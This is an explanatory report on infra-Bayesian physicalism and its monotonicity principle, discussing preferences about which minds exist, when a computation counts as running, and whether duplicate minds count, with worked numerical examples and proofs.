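# Preferences over which minds and computations exist

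## The wish for happy minds to exist and unhappy ones not to

In moral philosophy, population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, come to exist. Many people readily judge that it is good when a happy life comes into being and bad when a miserable one does, and much of population ethics starts from these two judgements. Someone who makes both has a preference about which minds exist, beyond any preference about how existing minds fare. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether either judgement is correct. More recently, one mathematical theory of idealised agents turned out to be unable to accommodate the judgement that it is bad when a miserable life comes into being.

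That theory is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. It describes agents that care about which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. In 2022 Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained it to Daniel Filan on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In the standard model of a learning agent, Kosoy said, rewards depend only on what the agent observes, but people also care about things they don't observe, such as a person suffering somewhere else. One attraction of the theory is that its agents can care about such things too. If the suffering is a computation, they can care whether the universe runs it. Filan took this to mean that an agent could want fewer such computations, or more.

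Kosoy then added the monotonicity principle, calling it "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". Filan tested it on two programs, one a happy person living a fun life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. As Filan understood the principle, the agent must either like both programs running or dislike both. Kosoy said yes, but then put it differently, saying that the agent cannot prefer that a program not run.

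Kosoy's wording is the accurate one, and it differs from Filan's in two ways. The agent cannot dislike both programs, because the theory rules out disliking any program. The agent also doesn't have to treat the two alike. The principle, as Kosoy and Appel state it in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), requires only that the agent never judge things to be better when fewer programs run. An agent may therefore want the happy person to exist and be indifferent to the unhappy one, but it cannot count the unhappy person's existence as bad.

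### Minds, losses and lives worth living

A computation, or program, is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, such as the method children learn at school for adding long numbers. It is defined separately from the physical thing that carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers could all implement the same abstract procedure. Computationalism holds that a mind is a computation and exists wherever something runs that computation. Roughly, a computation runs when the physical world would differ if the computation's output differed. On this view, an exact simulation of a person is as much a person as the original. Marcus Ogren's *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) extends the idea beyond minds, so that whether anything exists depends on whether the universe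 runs a certain computation.

Many philosophers reject computationalism. They argue that simulating a mind need not produce thought, just as simulating the weather does not produce rain. Kosoy concedes that some people will find the commitment objectionable and others will find it liberating. The dispute matters for infra-Bayesian physicalism, but much less for the preferences this report compares, since a reader who rejects computationalism can replace "program" with "mind" and most of the questions still apply.

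A happy mind, in these terms, is a program together with the inputs of a happy life. The same program might be miserable on other inputs. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that wants the universe to run the agent's source code on inputs that amount to a nice bath and some really tasty food.

Loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is by an agent's preferences. Economists more often use utility, where higher is better, but the difference is only notational. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's loss depends only on which programs run and what programs output.

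A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it, and a life worth not living contains more bad than good. A neutral life falls between the two. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that rank populations, Greaves notes that philosophers usually set zero well-being at the point where life becomes worth living. Lives just above that point still count as good, and the online introduction *Population ethics* stresses that a person whose life is barely worth living has reason to be glad to exist.

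Filan's unfortunate person wishes not to exist. That wish is evidence of a life below the line, but it does not put the life there by definition, because someone may have the same wish during one terrible month of a good life. Outsiders may also draw the line elsewhere. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, mention strict negative utilitarians, who count suffering and ignore happiness. They would consider a life of 95% happiness and 5% suffering bad on balance, even if the person living it judged it well worth living.

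### Four patterns of preference

Let S be the set of minds that exist, and L(S) the loss an agent assigns to a world with exactly those minds. Suppose a new mind m is added to S and everyone already in S stays equally well off. Let h be an added mind whose life is worth living, and u one whose life is worth not living. Four patterns of preference matter for what follows.

| Pattern | Condition | Example |
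|---|---|---|
| Never worse (monotone) | L(S ∪ {m}) ≤ L(S) for every m | An agent welcomes a happy newcomer and is indifferent to a miserable one. |
| Better if happy, worse if unhappy (two-way) | L(S ∪ {h}) < L(S) and L(S ∪ {u}) > L(S) | A couple would think it good to have a happy child and bad to have one who lived in constant pain. |
| Neutral if happy, worse if unhappy | L(S ∪ {h}) = L(S) and L(S ∪ {u}) > L(S) | A couple sees a child's future pain as a reason against having it, but its future joy as no reason in favour. |
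| Never better | L(S ∪ {m}) ≥ L(S) for every m | Someone thinks an empty planet no worse than one full of contented people. |

The monotone and two-way patterns conflict as soon as a single unhappy mind is possible:

Monotone: L(S ∪ {u}) ≤ L(S).
Two-way: L(S ∪ {u}) > L(S).

No assignment of losses satisfies both lines, whatever weight the agent gives to happy minds. If every possible mind were happy, there would be no conflict, and the two-way preference would be one kind of monotone preference.

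Suppose a two-way agent's loss is the number of unhappy minds minus the number of happy ones, while a monotone agent's loss is minus the number of happy ones. A world of ten happy people scores −10 for both. Adding one miserable person raises the two-way agent's loss to −9 and leaves the monotone agent's unchanged. If both are then offered a package of one more happy person and a million more miserable ones, the two-way agent refuses, because its loss would rise to 999,990. The monotone agent accepts, because its loss would fall to −11, even though it has no liking for misery.

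The agents of the original infra-Bayesian physicalism have the monotone pattern. The closest philosophical view is the much weaker Mere Addition Principle, which Greaves states as the claim that adding people with lives worth living never makes an outcome worse. The principle doesn't cover lives that are not worth living. The total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, has the two-way pattern, as do critical-level views for lives far enough above zero. The procreation asymmetry combines neutrality about happy lives with opposition to unhappy ones. Frick (2014) defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* as a claim about moral reasons rather than about the value of outcomes. David Benatar and Christoph Fehige hold views on which adding a life never makes an outcome better.

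An agent that did not care who exists would satisfy both the first and last conditions in the table, since each allows equality. Greaves also discusses this position as the Neutrality Principle, on which adding a person without affecting anyone else's well-being makes the world neither better nor worse. So a monotone agent must never count a mind's existence against an outcome, but it need not prefer that more minds exist.

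In a study by Caviola and colleagues, 157 American laypeople judged, on average, that adding a happy person makes a world better and adding an unhappy person makes it worse. They imagined a world of one million people with exactly neutral lives, then added one person at either +100 (the best possible happiness) or −100 (the worst possible suffering). They rated the new world against the old from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The happy addition averaged 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08, about the same distance from the midpoint. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to affect the ratings more.

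A follow-up with 369 participants showed each person only one of the two cases and varied the starting world. In an empty world, adding a happy person averaged 5.64 and adding an unhappy one 2.38. In a world of ten billion, the averages were 4.74 and 3.14, which is milder but still symmetrical. Participants in the first study also rated adding a neutral person as a slight improvement, at 4.23. This may reflect a slight preference for more minds as such, though one far too weak to make adding an unhappy person seem good.

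Caviola and colleagues also report an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought that the prospects of a life full of happiness and of one full of suffering were both morally relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought that the suffering was relevant but the happiness was not.

*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, by David Reinstein, summarises two expert evaluations of the Caviola study. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, and expects their answers to change with the populations they can choose between. The other, who is anonymous, objects that the questions push people into a utilitarian way of thinking, and that an average of differing moral positions may be nobody's view. The objection about averages is serious here because a mean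 of 5.06 for the happy addition is compatible with a sizeable minority answering 4, and anyone who did so while giving the unhappy addition a lower score has the asymmetric pattern. The added people were also at the extreme ends of the happiness scale, and all the participants were American. The two-way preference is probably widespread, but the studies do not show that it is close to universal.

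### Coherent, usable, right

The wish for happy minds to exist and unhappy ones not to raises the questions of whether it makes sense, whether anyone could act on it, and whether it is morally correct. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one rarely settles the others.

The wish seems to be consistent. The two-way agent above, whose loss is the number of unhappy minds minus the number of happy ones, ranks every finite population without contradiction. Kosoy and Appel grant that preferences contrary to their principle seem coherent, and add that humans arguably have them, since we can imagine worlds that we would call net negative. In the follow-up by Caviola and colleagues, participants could answer that the question made no sense to them or that they did not know, and fewer than 2% did so. This is weak evidence that the wish is consistent, but it suggests that the wish is intelligible.

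Kosoy's difficulty concerns the second question. Kosoy told Filan that it is "not meaningful" for an agent of this kind to try to prefer that a program not run, because the agent can never be sure that the program is not running and always plans for the worst case. This difficulty comes from the agent's beliefs and the way it decides, and it could arise even for a being whose wish is sensible. Someone may sincerely hope that nothing is suffering in galaxies too distant for any signal to reach, yet never face a choice that the hope could affect. Ogren's 2025 revision removes the obstacle by changing how the agent gets from its picture of physics to its beliefs about which programs run, so that it can be confident that some do not. The revision makes the two-way preference usable but does not argue that an agent ought to have it.

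Population ethicists mostly argue about whether the wish is morally right. Showing that it is coherent and usable does little to settle this. An agent that wanted as many miserable minds as possible would be coherent, and even monotone, but hardly anyone would call its preference good. A follower of Benatar can agree that the two-way preference is coherent and that people act on it every day when they decide to have children, yet still hold that its approval of new happy lives is a mistake. Kosoy and Appel consider extending their constraint to ethics by accepting its odd consequences as guidance on what to want, but they place this option last in a list ordered roughly by plausibility.

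## When a computation counts as running, and whether copies count

If a mind exists wherever its program runs, a preference that a miserable mind not exist depends on what counts as running that program. If a rock ran a program whenever someone could devise a scheme pairing the rock's successive states with the program's steps, every rock would run every mind, and no choice could affect which minds exist. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a stricter test for whether a program is running. It also implies that a second run of the same program adds nothing, which is hard to accept when the program is a mind in pain.

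### Why value attaches to programs

Kosoy and Appel don't let an agent's loss depend directly on the state of the physical world, because each theory of physics describes that state in its own terms. An agent that wants paperclips may discover that the best theory contains only quantum fields. It would then need a rule for translating field configurations into paperclips, and any such rule is long and arbitrary compared with the laws of physics. The rule also makes absurd theories look simple, because an agent that has it needs only a few extra words to describe a theory in which a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

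Programs avoid this because a program is the same program under every theory of physics. An agent of this kind that values paperclips picks a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a clear meaning, and wants the universe to run that model with many paperclips in it. But the agent is then indifferent to the physics underlying the model. When Filan asked about a quantum universe in which a computer simulates a classical one, and a classical universe in which a computer simulates a quantum one, Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss could not distinguish them.

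### The outputs of programs and what the world shows about them

The theory starts with a finite list of programs, each with a particular input, so one person's program may appear many times with different inputs. The set Γ (gamma) contains every possible combination of outputs for the programs on the list. In a simple case with two programs, A and B, that each output either 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is A's output and the second is B's. Only one member is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Some programs never finish and so have no output, but the theory assigns them one anyway. Kosoy considers this harmless because no evidence could ever bear on the assigned output.

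A subset α (alpha) of Γ contains the possibilities compatible with the physical world. Kosoy describes it as what physics "encodes, or knows" about programs. Suppose a screen displays A's output, which is 1, and nothing depends on B. Then α is {10, 11}. A's output is 1 in both members, but B's output differs, so A is running and B is not. A smaller α means more programs are running. It is the whole of Γ if nothing depends on either program, and it has a single member if both run.

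Ogren illustrates this with 7 × 9. If members of α give different answers, then nobody has typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Any of these would have left a trace of the right answer in the world.

Some subsets can't be described by a simple list of running programs. For example, if α is {00, 11}, the world contains the information that A and B have the same output but not what that output is, so neither program runs on its own. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat "which programs run" as an approximation and α as the exact notion.

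We can also know something about a program that nothing runs. In Ogren's example, a straight man who dislikes getting wet can conclude that he would not enjoy being kissed by a man in a thunderstorm, without anything having computed exactly how his brain would respond. If all knowledge of a mind required running it, nobody could judge a possible life to be miserable without bringing it into existence.

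An agent's loss depends on a pair (y, α), where y is the correct assignment of outputs to programs and α is the set of assignments that the physical world leaves possible. Since y must belong to α, the physical world never rules out the correct assignment. With two programs there are 32 such pairs, since each of the four possible y's belongs to eight subsets. When a program runs, α already fixes its output, so y adds only the outputs of programs that don't run. Kosoy and Appel let the loss depend on those outputs too, and they use y to define what it means for an agent to follow a policy. The simpler notation L(S), where S is the set of existing minds, omits y, and adding a mind to S corresponds to shrinking α.

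### The test for running

An agent in this theory starts with a hypothesis that links the outputs of programs to physical outcomes. It might hold that whatever program A outputs will appear on a certain screen. To test whether A is running, the agent supposes that A outputs 0 and predicts the physical outcomes, then does the same for 1. If the two predictions have no outcome in common, the universe is running A. If they are identical, the agent has no reason to think the universe is running A. If they partly overlap, the overlap limits how much weight the agent can give to A not running. The bridge transform makes this comparison for all programs at once, turning beliefs about physics and programs into beliefs about α.

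Agents use the same test to find themselves in the world. In Kosoy's example for Filan, an agent decides which hand to lift when it sees a red room. Its program takes the sight of the room as input and gives "left" or "right" as output. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, and only if, the hypothesis implies that the world would look different depending on that output.

The comparison requires uncertainty about A's output. An agent that is certain what A outputs cannot suppose a different output, so A counts as running whatever the physical world is like. For example, on this theory the universe always runs 2 + 2, because everyone knows the answer.

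This makes the test look subjective, since it seems odd for a mind's existence to depend on how much somebody else knows about it. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry and tentatively answer that the agent is part of the universe too. Once the agent has learned a fact about a program, its memory is a physical trace of that fact, and any other agent who knows this should agree that the trace exists. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that agents would always agree, and list this as an open problem. The worry is smaller for minds than for arithmetic, because it is hard to see how anyone could be certain of the exact output of a whole human mind unless something had run it.

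### One program and a lamp

Suppose the list contains only one program, and the only physical fact that might depend on it is whether a lamp is lit. The agent has no idea which output is correct. It believes the lamp has a 0.7 probability of being lit if the output is 0, and 0.4 if the output is 1.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
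| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The usual measure of how far apart two such rows are is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3.

Now let p be the probability that the program runs. When it doesn't run, the lamp must behave in the same way whatever the output would have been. The lamp is lit with probability 0.4 when the output is 1, so the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is lit is at most 0.4. The lamp is dark with probability 0.3 when the output is 0, so the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is dark is at most 0.3. Adding these bounds shows that 1 − p is at most 0.7, so p is at least 0.3.

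The limit can be reached. Suppose the program runs with probability 0.3. When it runs, the lamp is lit for output 0 and dark for output 1. When it doesn't run, the lamp is lit with probability 4/7. The total probability that the lamp is lit is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.7 for output 0, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 for output 1. These match the agent's beliefs.

Kosoy and Appel prove both steps for any pair of distributions. They also prove that the bridge transform gives the same answer. The greatest weight that "not running" can receive, 0.7 in this example, is one minus the total variation distance. Suppose an agent wants the program to run, and assigns a loss of 1 if it doesn't and 0 if it does. The agent plans for the worst case, so it uses an expected loss of 0.7.

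The weight of "not running" is at most 0.7. It could be zero, because the same probabilities would arise if the program ran every time and controlled an unreliable lamp. Kosoy's agents can never rule out this possibility.

### Why Kosoy does not count copies

α does not record how many times a program runs. If one computer displays A's output, every member of α assigns A the same output, and a second computer displaying that output doesn't change α. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of an agent with a certain input or 80, and that the number is "not even a well-defined thing".

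Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and moving them into the same room presumably changes nothing. But a single computer could replace both servers and compute every byte twice, to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays. If that still counts as two copies, then a computer with thick wires might also contain more of the AI than one with thin wires. Kosoy sees no principled place to draw the line between these cases, and concludes that a program either runs or doesn't, perhaps with some probability in between.

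Only exact duplicates merge in this way. The same program with the inputs "red room" and "green room" is two entries on the list, and both can run. In the original theory, a selfish agent with several such histories counts only the best-off one, but that is a separate rule about its loss. An agent could also care about a larger program that contains the same person twice, such as a simulated town with identical inhabitants, because the larger program is its own entry. But an agent whose loss is the number of unhappy minds minus the number of happy ones has to count ten exact duplicates of a happy person as one.

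Extra hardware can still make it more certain that a program runs at all. If a second lamp responds to the program just as the first does, but independently, the total variation distance between the two outputs rises from 0.3 to 0.33, so "not running" can receive at most 0.67. The calculation is the same whether the second lamp belongs to another computer running the program again or is another display on the first computer.

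### Bostrom's case for counting them

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the opposite answer, which he calls Duplication, on which a conscious brain that exists in duplicate produces two experiences that feel exactly alike. On the rival view, Unification, there is one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom also assumes that a powerful enough computer running a suitable program would be conscious, so his disagreement with Kosoy doesn't come from rejecting computationalism.

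Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. There is one experience at the start and, if Duplication is true, two at the end. Bostrom places the change when the insulation goes in, since pulling the halves apart only adds distance. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half, so the halves work as a single machine. Afterwards, the halves would behave differently if they received different inputs.

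This gives definite answers to most of Kosoy's cases. Two unconnected servers are two copies, even in the same room. Thick wires make no extra copy, because nothing inside them separates one part from another. Bostrom describes a circuit similar to the redundant computer, with two of every basic component, in which the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. He counts one experience there, because a single logic gate does far too little to support an experience of its own. If the two streams ran side by side through a large part of the circuit for long enough before merging, fragments of a second experience would appear. On this account, a machine that compares its two results after every byte holds one mind, and a machine that compares them once a day holds two for most of the day. The answer is not arbitrary, but it has the uncomfortable implication that the amount of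 pain depends on how often the machine checks for errors.

Hard cases remain when the insulation is imperfect and lets signals through at random. Bostrom considers whether such a machine might support 1.78 experiences. He argues that this oddity does not depend on Duplication, because it also arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Such a computer might happen to carry out every step of a mind's program correctly, and if its parts were only somewhat reliable, there would be no precise point separating computation from luck. Bostrom prefers to say that the amount of experience can be a fraction, such as 0.85 of a mind.

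Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of consciousness in general. Most naturalistic theories base consciousness on processes that come in degrees and can partly overlap, such as the sharing of information across a brain. It would be surprising if such processes always produced a sharp boundary between one subject and two, or between none and one. If they are right, Kosoy's puzzle cases show that the number of copies is sometimes fractional or indeterminate, but not that two servers on different continents count as no more than one. There can still be more copies in one case than in another, just as one sky can have more clouds than another even when neither has an exact number.

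The test for whether a computation is running supports Kosoy's position better than the puzzle cases do. Kosoy and Bostrom both rely on what would happen if something were different. Kosoy varies the output of the abstract program, which changes all the copies together and so cannot distinguish them. If 2 + 2 were 5, for example, every working calculator would show 5. Bostrom varies the inputs to a particular piece of hardware, which can change one copy and leave the other alone. An agent that cares about which mathematical facts have left a trace in the world has no reason to count the traces, though an agent that cares about experiences might well have one. Computationalism alone does not decide which of these a preference about minds should track.

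### A second run of the same misery

The disagreement is sharpest for a mind in pain. Suppose 80 servers all run the same suffering mind with the same inputs. On Kosoy's account, switching off 79 of them does not reduce the pain, switching off the last one ends it, and starting an eighty-first would do no harm. On Bostrom's account, each server adds an equal share of the pain, so switching one off removes that share, and starting an eighty-first would be as bad as starting any other.

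Bostrom treats this as evidence for Duplication. There seems to be a strong moral reason not to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so that reason disappears, at least for someone concerned with how much pain there is. It also seems far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

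Bostrom also appeals directly to intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might suddenly start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had already occurred in a distant galaxy. This argument is less persuasive because his own definition of Unification allows one experience to rest on several brains at once, so a brain need not stop producing experience when it enters a state that another brain has already been in.

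Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's (1990) thought experiment, your brain and an exact duplicate lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same stimulation. A researcher swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time, until the brains have changed places. You never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so perhaps you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the case raises a puzzle about personal identity but doesn't change the number of experiences. There are two lumps of brain matter throughout the operation, and each can have its own experience.

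The two accounts rarely give different counts in ordinary life. Two people with very similar miseries differ in their memories and surroundings, so their programs have different inputs and count separately even on Kosoy's account. Exact duplicates are realistic only for minds on digital computers, which can repeat a run exactly. The limitation is serious for those minds, and it doesn't depend on monotonicity. Ogren's revision still defines the loss on pairs (y, α), so even an agent that wants a miserable program not to run has no way to object to running it again.

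### A universe in which every mind already runs

If space is infinite and contains infinitely many planets, then every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Bostrom points out that random physical processes have some chance of producing any given brain state, and an infinite universe gives them infinitely many opportunities. Under Unification, nobody could then add any pain or pleasure to the world, or prevent any. Kosoy's agents seem to face the same result, because α would already show every mind running no matter what the agents did.

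The theory can partly avoid this. A pattern that arises by pure chance may fail the test for running, since it would have looked the same whatever the program's true output was. The agent's decision is also the output of a program, so it takes effect everywhere that program runs. If the agent decides not to hurt someone, it spares the victim on every planet where exactly the same agent faces the same choice. But in an infinite universe there should be other planets where a slightly different agent decides otherwise and an exactly similar victim suffers. That victim's program runs in the ordinary way, not by chance, and the first agent can't prevent the suffering.

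On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, which could fill the world with minds even if space is finite. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian physicalism supports a different picture, in which measurements ordinarily have single results and the universe runs as few programs as the observed statistics allow. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines a computationalist interpretation in more detail, but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy treats the fewest running programs as the worst case, which is correct for a monotone agent but may not hold for an agent that wants some programs not to run.

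Kosoy and Appel reply more generally that a hypothesis on which everything happens anyway has little influence on what the agent does, because the loss under that hypothesis is about the same for every policy. Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to an infinite universe and 1% to a small one, and can prevent some misery that has a loss of 1. In the infinite universe the loss is 1 whatever the agent does. In the small universe prevention lowers the loss to 0. Prevention therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.01, and the agent will choose it if it adds no loss of its own. The agent does the right thing here, but only because the universe might be small, which is a strange reason to help. If helping added the same loss in both universes, an added loss of 0.02 would be enough to stop the agent, and an agent certain that the universe was infinite would never help.

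Bostrom also argues from evidence that copies count. Suppose the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few observers will still measure 3.1 because of faulty equipment or hallucination. Our reading of 2.7 is evidence for the true value because far more observers get that reading when it is correct. If each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it, that difference in numbers disappears, and the reading no longer favours one temperature over the other. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) argues that ordinary Bayesian updating can test theories of such universes, provided that each theory yields probabilities for what we should expect to observe. Bostrom gets those probabilities by counting observers, so anyone who refuses to count copies needs another way to get them.

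Even if copies count, an infinite universe poses a problem for an agent that judges worlds by their total suffering. If infinitely many people already suffer, one more does not make the total larger, so the agent will be as indifferent to torture as one that ignores copies. A torturer still creates an additional pain, but this gives an agent a reason against torture only if it cares about the difference its action makes.

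## Why the monotone framework cannot express the wish that a mind not run

The test for running allows an agent to dislike a program. The agent's loss assigns a number to every pair (y, α), where y is the correct outputs and α is the set of outputs that the physical world leaves possible. The agent could give high numbers to the pairs in which a miserable mind runs. This dislike loses its effect only when the agent combines these numbers with its beliefs to make a choice. The agent plans for the worst case, and its beliefs always leave open that any given program is running. A short proof shows that disliking a program then does not affect what the agent does.

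### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary probability distribution gives each possibility a weight, and the weights add up to one. An infra-Bayesian agent instead holds a set of weightings. For example, it might think that a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, without regarding any value in that range as more likely than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The weights in each weighting may also add up to less than one. If the set contains a weighting, it also contains every weighting that gives no possibility a higher weight, and if it contains two weightings, it contains every mixture of them.

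To evaluate a loss f, the agent works out the expected loss under every weighting θ in its set Θ and takes the highest:

Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) f(x).

The expected loss is 6 if the agent loses 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and it is also 6 if the losses are swapped. No single probability of heads would give both results. As long as losses are zero or more, a weighting that is lower everywhere than another never produces the maximum, so the examples below can ignore the smaller weightings.

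*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an essay critical of the theory, describes the agent as playing against a malevolent deity called Murphy, who must obey certain laws. The agent learns these laws by noticing what does not go wrong. If the chair in its room stays intact, some law must be protecting the chair, at least for now. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to rival hypotheses and averages over them, so it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds, and it can learn that most disasters are not happening, but it cannot learn that a program is not running.

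### Why any program might be running

The bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about programs and physics into weightings on triples (y, α, x), where x is the physical state. A weighting must satisfy two conditions. First, y must belong to α wherever the weighting has weight. Second, if y is replaced with another assignment, by any rule, and the weight is deleted wherever the new assignment lies outside α, the remaining weight must fit the agent's original beliefs about programs and physics. The second condition is there because if the world leaves a program's output open, the output could have been different with no physical difference, and the agent's beliefs must allow for that.

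Now take a weighting that satisfies both conditions and shrink α in some of the triples, keeping y inside it. A smaller α means that more programs are running. The second condition then deletes more, so less weight remains. Since the agent's beliefs contain every smaller weighting, the new weighting satisfies both conditions too. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.4 this way. The proposition states that the bridge transform's results are downward closed, meaning that weight can always move towards more programs running.

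In the extreme case, α shrinks until it contains only y, and every program on the list is running. Ogren's *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* points out that every belief the original transform produces includes this possibility. Weight cannot always move to a larger α. If a screen reliably displays program A's output, for example, no weight can go to an α that leaves that output open. The agent can therefore be certain that A is running, but never that some other program B is not.

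The reason, Kosoy told Filan, is that an agent can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and each description might be a rough version of a more detailed one. There may always be a further level, and it may contain programs that the rougher description misses. Below the quantum fields, Kosoy said, something unknown might encode lots of suffering humans.

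Suppose a rough description of a house records only whether the lights are on, which depends on program A but not on program B. A refinement, meaning a more detailed description that agrees with the rough one, also records the memory of a computer in the basement, which depends on B. Under the refinement, both programs are running. If the agent had concluded from the rough description that B was not running, the extra detail would contradict that belief. Kosoy and Appel want extra detail only to narrow the agent's beliefs, and they state in Proposition 2.10 that the agent's detailed beliefs, translated back into the rough terms, fall within its rough beliefs. The rough beliefs must therefore already have included the possibility that B was running.

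Proposition 2.9 extends this requirement to an agent that keeps its description of the world but rules out some of its weightings. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a small example of how the requirement can fail without downward closure. The example has one program with two possible outputs and only one possible physical state, so nothing physical can depend on the output. An agent with no idea which output is correct might conclude that the program is not running. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, it must conclude that the program is running, because in this theory a program with a known output always counts as running. Learning the output therefore forces the agent to accept a possibility it had excluded.

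### What the worst case does to a loss

Given any loss L, Kosoy and Appel define a second loss, L_max:

L_max(y, α) = the highest value of L(y, β) over every β that contains y and lies within α.

Since a smaller set means more programs running, L_max is the greatest loss that could result from adding programs to those already running, or from adding none. The more programs are already running, the fewer ways there are to add others, so the maximum cannot rise and L_max is always monotone.

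Proposition 3.1 says that an agent with downward-closed beliefs Θ gets the same answer from both losses:

Θ(L) = Θ(L_max).

L_max is never lower than L, so Θ(L_max) is at least as high as Θ(L). To show that it is no higher, take the weighting, among those the agent holds, that gives L_max its greatest expected value. Move the weight on each pair (y, α) to the pair (y, β), with β contained in α, at which L is highest. The agent must also hold this new weighting because its beliefs are downward closed. The expected value of L under the new weighting equals that of L_max under the old one, so Θ(L) is at least as high as Θ(L_max).

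This is the source of the monotonicity principle. Kosoy and Appel show that a non-monotone loss has no effect beyond that of its nearest monotone version, and conclude that one might as well require losses to be monotone. They do not show that a non-monotone loss contradicts itself. Averaging over hypotheses does not make the two losses differ, because they agree under each hypothesis. Comparing policies does not make them differ either. To judge a policy, the agent sets aside the possibilities in which its own program departs from that policy, but the possibility that somebody else's program is running remains.

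The case of one program and an unreliable lamp shows the effect in numbers. The greatest weight that "not running" could receive there was 0.7. If the program's absence costs the agent 9 and its presence costs nothing, the worst case is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If its presence costs 9 and its absence costs nothing, the worst case is that the program runs for certain, which costs 9. The agent might try to improve matters by changing what depends on the program:

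| What depends on the program | Greatest weight on "not running" | Expected loss if absence costs 9 | Expected loss if presence costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp that always shows the output | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Two independent unreliable lamps | 0.67 | 6.03 | 9 |
| One unreliable lamp | 0.7 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Nothing the agent knows of | 1 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to add a second lamp, and a better reason to install a reliable one. An agent that wants the program not to run has no reason to do anything, because even if it disconnected every lamp and smashed the computer, the program might be running somewhere else, and the agent's expected loss would still be 9.

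### A happy program and an unhappy one

Suppose there are two programs, a happy mind H and an unhappy mind U. For simplicity, we ignore cases in which the world settles only part of a program's output. The agent starts with a two-way preference. Its loss is 5 when neither program runs, and H's existence lowers that loss by 3 while U's raises it by 4.

| Programs running | Loss L | Worst result of adding programs | L_max |
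|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | U alone | 9 |
| H alone | 2 | H and U | 6 |
| U alone | 9 | U alone | 9 |
| H and U | 6 | H and U | 6 |

Preventing U is worth 4 by the agent's own figures but nothing in its choices, because L_max is the same with or without U (9 when H is absent, 6 when H is present). Creating H is worth 3 both by the agent's figures and in its choices. The agent's choices therefore still reflect its attitude to happy minds, but not its attitude to unhappy ones.

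This can reverse a choice. Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons. As far as it can tell from its physics, the first leaves neither mind running and the second creates both. By the agent's own figures, the first button is better, at 5 against 6. But its expected losses are 9 for the first button and 6 for the second, so it presses the second. It creates both minds, including a miserable one, even though it ranks that outcome below an empty world.

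The same thing happens to the two-way agent whose loss is the number of unhappy minds minus the number of happy ones. The worst case is always that every unhappy mind on the list is already running, so L_max is a fixed number minus the number of happy minds. This agent therefore makes the same choices as the monotone agent.

The wish itself is consistent, since the figures 5, 2, 9 and 6 rank the four outcomes without contradiction. An agent that could be sure U was not running would act on that ranking, and Kosoy's revised bridge transform, which Ogren sets out in *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, makes this possible. The obstacle comes from combining the original transform's beliefs with a rule of planning for the worst.

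### What the agent can still prefer

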